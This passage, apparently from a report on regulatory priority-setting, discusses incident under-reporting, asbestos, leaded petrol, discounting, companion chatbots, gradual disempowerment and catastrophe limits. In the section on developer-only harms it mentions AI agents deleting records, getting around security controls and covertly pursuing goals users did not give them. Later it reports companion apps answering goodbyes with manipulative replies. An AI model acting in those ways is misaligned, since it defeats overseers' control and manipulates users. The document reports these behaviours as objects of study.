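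The future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer had proposed giving such questions to a small central group of experienced civil servants, less exposed to public alarm. Kunreuther and Slovic objected that more technical analysis cannot settle a conflict about values or make people trust an agency. Distrust has practical effects even when the fears behind it are exaggerated. In the 1980s, companies applied to build 81 hazardous waste facilities but built only six, largely because of local opposition. Kunreuther and Slovic wanted the people affected to help assess risks and decide what to do about them. That is sensible for siting a waste plant, where the neighbours know they are affected, but it is harder to arrange when people don't know they are being harmed.

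### How regulators choose in practice

Public opinion is only one influence on an agency's priorities. Baldwin and Black interviewed officials and reviewed earlier research, mostly on British regulators, and sorted the influences into three groups: ways of thinking, operating constraints and reputational pressures.

How officials think about risk determines which hazards they recognize. Before the 2008 financial crisis, most financial regulators believed it was enough to check that each bank was sound. They did not recognize the danger from connections between banks, so scoring hazards more carefully would not have put it on their lists.

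The law, funding and the daily experience of inspectors all constrain which hazards a regulator tackles. US officials knew before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 that new offshore drilling methods posed serious environmental risks, but they had no rules that let them act. Environmental agencies in Britain and Ireland rely largely on licence fees, and companies that pay for a licence want to see an inspector on site. This expectation favours hazards an inspector can find at a single site over those that arise across an industry.

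Inspectors also tend to notice what they meet most often. Inquiries into the explosions at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and the Buncefield fuel depot in England found that safety inspectors concentrated on problems such as slips and trips, and paid less attention to the risk of an explosion. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed, Britain's financial regulator was busy with the mis-selling of financial products and spent little time on whether a large bank might collapse. The slips and the mis-selling were real problems, and because they had already happened, they were easier to find and harder to put off.

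Concern for reputation also pushes regulators toward visible harms. Ireland's environmental agency treats bad smells as a priority because people complain about them so often. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has defined regulatory failure in terms of consumers' losses, but gives more weight to larger individual losses. If 1,000 people lose £3,000 each, that counts for more than 30,000 people losing £100 each, although both add up to £3 million. This makes sense because losing £3,000 can ruin someone. But customers may never notice a small loss, so the rule makes the agency less likely to pursue a widespread hidden harm.

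From 2009 the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) tried to choose more deliberately, by picking the most important environmental problems and assigning a project to each. Senior staff chose about half a dozen at first. The next year they asked a wide range of managers for suggestions, partly to avoid favouring the "pet projects of the loudest shouters", and cut a list of ten to six or seven. They still spread the projects across the organization so that no department would feel neglected.

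For enforcement, SEPA planned to classify companies by how well they kept to their licences, with labels from "criminal" through "careless" to "champion". Its choice of problems did not determine whom it would prosecute. SEPA also needed new legislation, because its income came from permits issued under four separate legal regimes. Consultation made the choice of projects fairer and won staff support, but SEPA would still have found it hard to take enforcement action against an environmental harm that no licence covered.

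Baldwin and Black don't object to an agency responding to public concern, provided it says so. But they warn against cherry-picking politically prominent issues while less visible and potentially more serious problems wait.

### When a low-risk site becomes a political problem

An agency that focuses on its worst hazards has to leave others almost alone, and one of those may later make the news. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how UK and Irish environmental regulators handled sites they rated as low risk, such as dry cleaners and septic tanks. The label mostly meant "low priority". If something went wrong at such a site, officials had to explain why they had rarely visited it and why they still planned to visit similar sites rarely. Evidence that extra inspections would have made little difference may not persuade people who have just lost their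 drinking water.

Political attention can suddenly pull staff away from the sites the agency would choose based on its own analysis. A low rating can also be wrong because of how the agency groups its risks. Suppose a river can absorb one tonne of fertilizer a year, and 2,000 farms each release one kilogram. An inspector who scores each farm separately would rate them all harmless, even though together they release twice what the river can absorb.

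Black and Baldwin suggest dividing low risks into four types, according to whether a site is harmless by nature or only because it is well run, and whether its risk is stable or could grow or accumulate. A small container yard may need almost no attention. A chemical store that is safe only because of a careful manager needs a check when the manager leaves. It is difficult for a regulator to detect such changes without spending much on monitoring. Many officials told Black and Baldwin that they often learned of them from complaints, which means the agency is again relying on harms that people can see.

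### Correcting the counts

Complaints and incident reports can still be useful if an agency knows what share of the harm they capture. It then divides the number of reports by that share. Suppose victims report one harm 80 percent of the time and another only 5 percent of the time:

| | Reports a year | Share reported | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 400 | 80% | 500 |
| Harm B | 100 | 5% | 2,000 |

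By reports, A is four times as common as B. After the correction, B is four times as common as A.

The corrected order depends heavily on the estimate of the smaller reporting share. If victims report harm B 10 percent of the time, there are 1,000 cases, and if they report it 2.5 percent of the time, there are 4,000. B still ranks first despite either error, because it remains the larger harm as long as the share is below 20 percent. An agency can calculate this threshold without knowing the share, and then ask whether the true figure could plausibly be above it.

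To estimate what share of harms is reported, the agency has to look where nobody has complained. Suppose it inspects 100 randomly chosen sites out of 10,000 and finds the problem at eight. About 800 sites probably have it, so if complaints had identified only 40, the share reported is about 5 percent. Without such a check, the agency may miss a rare hidden harm entirely. If 40 cases occur in a year and each has a 5 percent chance of being reported, there is a 13 percent chance that the agency receives no reports. It would then estimate that there were no cases, because dividing zero reports by any reporting share gives zero.

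This is the best argument for reserving some inspections for places that generate no complaints. The agency can keep responding to visible harms, which it probably must do to survive, while learning how much harm goes unreported. Some of the random visits will find nothing, and managers should expect critics to call those visits a waste.

### What AI incident databases miss

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, but they depend heavily on the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three such collections into a set of 9,705 articles, all from publicly available news media. Several articles may describe the same incident, so that total is not a count of harms.

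*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize that AI caused it, a record must exist, and that record must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. The pass rates multiply, so differences at each filter compound. If 96 percent of cases pass each filter, 78 percent reach the database, compared with only 5 percent if 60 percent pass each one.

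The harms most likely to reach incident databases are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims. Algorithmic bias may surface only through a lawsuit, and governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no account from a child, because every report came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone would report, so the databases probably undercount them.

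Incident counts for individual companies can also mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had told investors about their risks, and warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study's sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Its products might be more dangerous, but they also have a huge number of users and attract constant press coverage. A regulator would need at least the number of incidents per user to compare OpenAI with a smaller developer.

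Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI systems, notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, but failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is much the larger problem. For example, if the share of incidents reported fell from 20 to 10 percent while reports fell from 100 to 80, actual incidents would have risen from 500 to 800.

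Combining databases does not solve this. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If the same method were applied to incidents, two lists of 200 and 150 with 30 cases in common would suggest a total of 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. But the method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will share many cases and miss many of the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

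### Harm that only the developer can see

Some failures never reach a journalist because they happen inside a company. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might delete records or get around a security control on its developer's network. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), on AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users did not give them, argues that news-based databases are likely to miss many such cases because the cases are technical and have not killed anyone.

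Even a reported failure can be hard to explain from outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack the agent's activity logs and details of the system and the tools it used. A database can record that a chatbot insulted a minority group and label the cause as "bias", but only the developer or the company running the system has the records needed to find out which part of it failed.

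One remedy is a legal duty to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, which *Scheming in the wild* describes as slow. The duty also covers only incidents that a company has detected and recognized as serious. A reporting duty can therefore penalize the most careful companies. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one detects and reports 80 while the other reports 5, a regulator that inspects the company with the most reports will inspect the wrong one. It would do better to treat an unusually low number of reports as a reason to inspect, and to punish concealed incidents more heavily than reported ones.

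Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company noticed and kept quiet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff at developers who report catastrophic risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel later that year. Such channels cost a regulator little, and an employee may be able to tell it exactly which log to request. But they work only if an employee has noticed the problem and will risk their career to report it, so they can't replace inspections.

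### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings of human extinction from AI distract the public from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction suits the companies responsible for those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing for this distraction, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

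Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and all groups considered those harms more likely than existential ones.

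In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It was probably due to chance, since the third and largest experiment found no such effect.

Present harms also seem to raise more concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who want action on catastrophic risks might therefore do better to start with harms that people can already picture.

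The experiments are good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of risk, but they provide much less evidence about regulators. A reader can give high ratings to both discrimination and extinction, but an inspector who spends a week testing a model for help with biological weapons cannot spend the same week checking a hiring tool for bias. To find out whether work on existential risk takes staff time away from present harms, researchers would have to compare how an agency assigned its staff before and after it took on catastrophic risks.

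## How should slow, chronic harm be weighed against sudden harm?

Annual death counts leave out the deaths that current exposure to a hazard will cause decades later. HSE Network's *Workplace Fatalities Decline as Britain Remains Safest* (2026) reports that accidents at work killed 126 people in Great Britain in 2025/26. *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) attributes around 5,000 deaths a year there to asbestos, which Britain banned in 1999. Most of those people breathed in the dust decades ago. Inspections now cannot undo that exposure, so the higher death toll is no reason to move staff from scaffolding to asbestos. But a safety agency that ranked hazards by annual deaths in 1965 would have badly underrated asbestos while many of today's victims were being exposed to it.

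### A century of asbestos

A disease that takes 30 years to appear is harder to trace to its cause than an explosion, because it has no clear date or place of origin and the patient has usually been exposed to several other possible causes. By the time it appears, the officials who could have prevented it have left office. To prevent it, they would have had to impose immediate costs on companies, and they would have received no credit for the deaths they averted.

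Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor added that factories were now taking more care over dust. Nobody checked the patient's claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

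A British government study of 363 asbestos workers in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

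Bartrip's *Too little too late* argues that there was no compelling evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s, and that the earlier warnings look clear only in hindsight. This is a fair defence of what officials did before 1930, but it doesn't explain why they barely enforced the rules they had for nearly four decades afterwards.

Gee and Greenberg call one reason for such delays the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory halves its asbestos dust in 1950, and the disease takes 25 years to appear. Workers who fall ill in 1960 were exposed in 1935, so the company can blame conditions it has since corrected. Nobody can test whether the correction worked until 1975, and by then the company has probably cut the dust again and can repeat the argument. Smoking made the evidence even harder to interpret. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by about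 ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than 50.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen), would have spared some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or about 1,200 people for each year of delay. The study was for Greenpeace, which campaigns against such hazards, and any estimate of this kind depends on how quickly exposure would have fallen after a ban.

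### The same poison, fast and slow

Regulators responded very differently to the sudden and slow harms of leaded petrol. In October 1924, five workers who made the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other, and 35 more developed severe symptoms. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol, as Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

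At a government conference the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed the harm. An Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, replied that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings.

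A committee then studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It urged the Public Health Service to carry out longer studies, which never took place. For 40 years, the industry paid for all the research on the additive. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, according to UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*.

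McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead exposure in childhood had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. The estimate includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source. The researchers had to infer exposure before 1976 from petrol sales. A regulator that ranked hazards by deaths would have given this loss no weight.

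### What happens to a death in 30 years' time?

Even when a slow hazard kills people, the usual ways of counting deaths can make it look smaller. Suppose one hazard will kill 3,000 people in a single day, and another will kill the same number over 30 years, at 100 a year. But many agencies discount future deaths, as Morrall did in his table of regulations. At 3 percent a year, a death 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a death today.

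Counting life-years can widen the gap. The table assumes that the sudden event kills people of all ages, with 40 years left on average, while the slow disease kills older people with 12 years left.

| When 3,000 people die | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 5% | Life-years lost, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All today | 3,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 a year, starting next year | 1,960 | 1,537 | 36,000 |
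| 100 a year, starting in 31 years | 808 | 356 | 36,000 |

An agency that counts life-years and also discounts each death at 3 percent would weight the delayed disease about a twelfth as heavily as the sudden event. Counting life-years could instead favour the slow hazard if it harmed people in childhood.

Besides Tengs's argument about interest, another reason to discount future deaths is that medicine may find a cure before they happen. The argument against discounting is that someone who dies in 30 years loses as much as someone who dies today, whatever an investment would earn in the meantime.

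A regulator can sometimes avoid settling this argument by calculating the discount rate at which its priorities would switch, much as it can calculate a threshold for under-reported harms. If the delayed disease competes for staff with an accident hazard that will kill 1,000 people this year, the disease comes first only at a discount rate below about 2.5 percent. The regulator may also have reasons other than discounting to put the sudden event first. For example, 3,000 casualties at once in one town would overwhelm its hospitals, but 100 a year across a country would not.

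### Does delay favour acting or waiting?

Discounting gives less weight to harms that appear long after exposure, but the delay also makes it more dangerous to wait for proof. If each year of a chemical's use kills 100 people 30 years later, a regulator that bans it when the first deaths appear will be too late to save about 3,000 people. Some of the harm can't be undone either. Lead's effects on a child's brain are mostly permanent, and asbestos stays in buildings until somebody pays to remove it.

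Control also tends to get harder over time. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, society could easily change a technology's course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Companies can make this worse on purpose, as Harris explains in *Environmental Policy Making*. In the late 1970s, US carmakers planned to switch a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel, which would take an investment of $3 billion to $4 billion. EPA had evidence that the fumes might cause cancer but expected to wait about five years for useful studies of exposed workers. By then the carmakers might have sunk so much money into diesel that tight limits would be too costly, which gave them an incentive to invest faster. EPA kept its proposed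 emission limits without waiting for the studies. The expected demand for diesel cars never appeared.

The counter-argument is that waiting brings knowledge, and an agency that acts too early may force companies into spending they can never recover. Suppose a control costs $100 million, and the hazard is equally likely to do $300 million of harm or none. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $50 million. A one-year study would show whether the hazard is real, but a real hazard would do $20 million of harm in the meantime. The agency would then pay for the control only if it was needed, so waiting has a higher expected net benefit of $90 million.

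But this assumes that the control still costs $100 million after a year. If the industry has expanded and the cost has risen to $220 million, waiting is worth only $30 million. The two options break even at $180 million. So the choice depends on how fast the cost of control is rising compared with how fast the regulator is learning, and when a technology is spreading quickly, acting now may well be better.

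Harris recommends small steps that a regulator can reverse and learn from. In 1985, EPA suspected that the weedkiller cyanazine was getting into groundwater. It restricted use on vulnerable soils through the product label and required the manufacturers to monitor water. Later tests of 200 wells in vulnerable areas found no residues, and by early 1988 EPA had lifted the restriction. Farmers had close substitutes, so the mistaken restriction did them little harm. This approach suits a hazard that water samples can detect within three years. It would have worked less well for asbestos, because three years of monitoring could have measured the dust but not the cancers it caused.

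### Why the UK keeps two lists

The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn put hazards with long-delayed effects in a separate class, and the UK government now assesses slow risks separately too. Its National Risk Register covers emergencies, which a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) explains are discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years. A problem that worsens for 20 years without becoming an emergency doesn't meet that definition.

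The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, identifies 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, skills shortages and the effects of AI. Officials thought the usual method of estimating probability and impact worked poorly for risks that are already under way and affect many systems at once. They instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another. They also wanted planners to see that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, as when climate change makes storms more severe.

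Listing slow risks separately keeps them from always ranking below floods and terrorist attacks, but officials who have to choose between a chronic risk and an acute one still have no common scale for comparing them. The analysis is a planning aid, and the remedies it lists are examples that may not reflect current policy. Its entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, lost jobs and the resulting fall in income tax revenue, but not emotional dependence on chatbots.

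### Dependence on companion chatbots

Millions of people now talk to chatbots for company, and any harm from this would probably build up over years. In a survey that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, about a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. The institute also studied an online forum for users of companion chatbots, where some described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and poor sleep, when a service broke down. People who post there are likely to be the most attached users, so their reactions are weak evidence of how common dependence is.

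The best-known trial found signs of harm among heavy chatbot users but cannot show what causes it. Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had, but not how long they spent chatting, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

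Other experiments found a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both results could be true, since a companion that eases loneliness for an evening might still leave people lonelier after five years if it replaces their friends. Nobody has followed users for long enough to find out. A regulator that took the four-week trial as proof of safety, or of lasting damage, would repeat the mistake of the 1925 lead committee's readers, who treated a seven-month study as conclusive.

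A regulator could already measure a lot, however. Companies know how many hours their users spend chatting, how many of them are children, and how use changes over time. They can also test design changes on randomly chosen users, so an agency could ask them to measure loneliness among people who get a less engaging version. Some designs are questionable regardless of the long-term evidence. In a separate 2025 study of popular companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that the apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative reply, such as one that tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving.

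As with leaded petrol, sudden harm has prompted action first. After parents sued over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, California passed a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. One provision requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone with a test account can check whether a company sends these reminders, but nobody yet knows whether they reduce dependence.

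### Could AI do large-scale harm without a disaster?

Two theories suggest that slow harm from AI could eventually be as bad as a sudden catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the first "accumulative" risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes her scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage. Together they weaken institutions until society can no longer absorb shocks, and a chain of events brings it down. If this is right, a regulator that deals only with acute events may find each one harder to contain than the last.

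The second theory doesn't require a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, companies and states depend less on people. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and people who no longer earn wages have less to spend and cannot usefully go on strike.

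This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, so each manager has a reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses of human influence to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from the change can use the money to influence politics and culture. They think people might stay rich for a time while losing their say over what the economy produces, and in the worst case could become unable to afford food or energy.

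Jedlička objects that both theories describe a society that slides toward ruin without resisting. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, and they leave out strikes, political movements and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the process. History gives this objection some support, since campaigners, scientists and courts did eventually get lead out of petrol. But that took half a century, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken because AI would erode the economic and political power people need to resist. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and whether people would object while they still had that power.

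Some of that leverage can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. A sustained fall in either would be a warning, although it could have other causes and might come only after companies had reorganized around AI. A regulator could look for earlier signs, such as how often staff overrule an AI system's decisions on hiring or loans. It could also ask a bank to process a day's loan applications without AI to check whether staff still know how.

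Measuring a trend is much easier than finding someone to hold responsible for it. A company that replaces 50 clerks with software normally breaks no law, and neither do the 10,000 other companies that do the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to come "downstream", in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. Most of that is work for legislatures and tax and labour authorities, and an AI regulator that made gradual disempowerment its top enforcement priority would have almost nobody to inspect.

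Governments could enforce limits on asbestos and lead once they regulated exposure instead of waiting to prove each injury. An inspector in 1935 could not have shown which worker would develop cancer, but could have checked whether a factory had installed the required ventilation. Proper enforcement against asbestosis would also have prevented some of the cancers that nobody yet knew about. The EPA could limit the lead in a gallon of petrol without tracing any child's lost IQ points to a particular refinery. For companion chatbots, the equivalent might be limits on manipulative replies when users try to say goodbye, or on children's hours of use. For gradual disempowerment, the nearest equivalent is perhaps a duty to keep a competent person in charge of certain decisions. An inspector could check this, but nobody has shown that such duties would be enough to stop it.

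## How much weight should an unlikely catastrophe get?

A catastrophe that has never happened does not appear in death counts, but an agency can still compare it with other hazards by expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. An event that would kill a million people and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year has the same expected loss as a hazard that kills 100 people every year.

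The two hazards would look very different to an agency's staff. Over 30 years, the steady hazard kills 3,000 people, while the catastrophe has a 99.7 percent chance of killing nobody. Staff who spent their whole careers on the catastrophe would almost certainly have no result to point to. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, imagine measures that cut the chance of another attack like that of September 11, 2001 from 10 to 5 percent over a decade, which would be a major achievement even though nobody could tell that it had happened.

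Some unlikely catastrophes are never analysed. In the United States, a White House office reviews the costs and benefits of the rules that agencies propose, but it has little say over what they choose to work on. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that the office therefore never reviews a decision to do nothing about pandemics or advanced AI, even though governments are more likely to worsen such risks by inaction than by action. He wants the office to search across government for catastrophic risks that are worth the cost of reducing.

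### Is a death in a catastrophe worse?

The case for equal weight is that each person who dies in a catastrophe loses as much as someone who dies alone on a building site. If an agency could save 100 expected lives a year by working on the steady hazard and 60 by working on the catastrophe, choosing the catastrophe would mean 40 more deaths a year on average. Everyday language makes the comparison harder. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that smoking kills 400,000 Americans a year, but nobody calls it a catastrophe because the deaths are separate. A natural disaster that killed as many people would be a monumental catastrophe.

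The best reason to give the catastrophe more weight is that it does further damage. A million deaths within a few weeks could disable the hospitals, food supply and government that the survivors depend on. If 500,000 more people died as a result, the expected loss would be 150 deaths a year instead of 100. An agency can add these deaths to its estimate without treating any death as worse than another. It then has to explain how it arrived at the extra 500,000, whereas a general multiplier for large accidents would hide that reasoning.

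Some losses also rule out recovery. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second ends human history. Livermore makes a similar point about cost-benefit analysis, which would value the lives of everyone alive at the time but miss all the lives that could have followed. People who give no weight to possible future lives will not accept this argument. It also applies only to extinction and perhaps to a permanent collapse, so it gives no extra weight to an explosion that kills 500 people.

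Regulators also lose the chance to learn by trial and error. That is a good reason to start work before the first catastrophe, but it seems too weak to justify counting the deaths more heavily.

### Limits that tighten as accidents get larger

Safety regulators had to decide how to treat large accidents long before frontier AI. Many of them use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. For every number of deaths N, the curve shows how often an accident at a site is expected to kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a site breaches the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point.

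Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of the line determines how much rarer a large accident has to be than a small one. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare with a slope of -1, and a hundred times as rare with a slope of -2. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the first slope risk neutral and the second risk averse.

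Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set its limit at a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took the figure from the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The table extends the limit from that point along both slopes and adds the Dutch line for industrial sites, which has a slope of -2.

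| Deaths in one accident | British point, slope -1 | British point, slope -2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 billion |

Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 a year in every row of the first column of limits. In the second column, it gives 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so under the slope of -2, each death in a 5,000-death accident counts 100 times as much as a death in a 50-death accident. The Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and may approve a site above it if they give reasons.

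A Dutch committee on flood defences used a different method to account for aversion to large accidents. It proposed a national limit on a score equal to expected annual deaths plus three times their standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. If the steady hazard kills about 100 people a year in unrelated accidents, the standard deviation is about 10 and the score is 130. The catastrophe with the same expected deaths has a standard deviation of about 10,000 and scores 30,100, which makes it more than 200 times as serious by this formula.

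HSE moved in the opposite direction with its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn. The guidance extended a line from the 50-death point at a slope of -1. HSE said recent research had cast doubt on explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents, and it preferred expected deaths as the measure.

British regulators can still give large accidents more weight through the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test. HSE divides risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A company in the middle band must keep reducing its risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The inspectors' guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggested upper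 limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. A company near the unacceptable band might therefore have to spend £16.5 million to prevent one expected death, while one near the bottom of the middle band might have to spend only a little over £1.65 million.

HSE's advice on enforcement was less consistent. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the agency's lawyers as advising staff, in connection with enforcement priorities, that decisions about gross disproportion should reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where many people could die together but no individual faced a high risk. Under that policy, a site could be high on the list of concerns and still face no legal action over its societal risk.

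FN limits also have a logical fault, because grouping systems together can make them look safer when the risk hasn't changed. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, consider one system that kills 10 people once in 10 years on average and another that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each exactly meets a limit of 1/N. When the two are assessed together, with the limit doubled to allow for two systems, the pair reaches only 55 percent of it.

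The safer of two sites can also fail a limit-line test, because the result depends only on the point where a site's curve comes closest to the line. Under the British limit, which has a slope of -1, Site A fails if its one possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 10,000. That is 0.011 expected deaths a year. Site B could have accidents that kill 1, 10 or 100 people, and its curve stays 1 percent below the limit at each of those sizes. It passes, with about 0.028 expected deaths a year. Evans and Høj prefer to minimize average harm, which seems right for choosing which site to inspect first. The curve is still worth drawing, because it shows an agency how much of that average comes from rare, large events.

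### Can a regulator ignore tiny probabilities?

Many agencies ignore events below a set probability rather than giving them extra weight. Lawyers call such a cut-off "de minimis". *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collects US examples. Under EPA's rules, an abandoned waste site needs no cleanup if it adds less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a heavily exposed person. Army engineers have designed many levees to withstand the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year, in effect ignoring larger floods.

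Adler argues that no moral theory would recommend these cut-offs to a decision-maker who had unlimited time and followed the theory faithfully. If the aim is to do the most good on average, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability, even below one in a million. A cut-off on individual risk can also lead an agency to ignore a hazard that kills many people. If 300 million people each face a 0.9 in a million risk of death, about 270 of them will die, but the agency dismisses the hazard. It may then regulate a hazard that exposes 100 people to a risk of 1 in 100,000, which would cause an expected 0.001 deaths.

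Adler thinks theories based on rights do no better. He imagines someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger for thrills, using a bomb with a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, few people would say that the odds had made the act harmless.

The remaining defence of cut-offs is that they save time, since an agency with 20 staff can't investigate every suggested way the world might end. Adler accepts that this could justify some cut-offs but says nobody has a good method for telling which ones. He also doubts that cut-offs make officials easier to supervise, because whether a risk falls below one in a million usually depends on an assessment that experts can dispute.

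For catastrophes, a cut-off on probability alone is especially hard to defend. An event with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. An agency would do better to limit the staff time it spends on a first look at each unlikely hazard, and to raise that limit when the possible loss is larger. Britain already doesn't apply its cut-off strictly. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one in 1.5 million members of the public a year. That risk is in HSE's broadly acceptable band, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks to save money.

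### When the tail decides the answer

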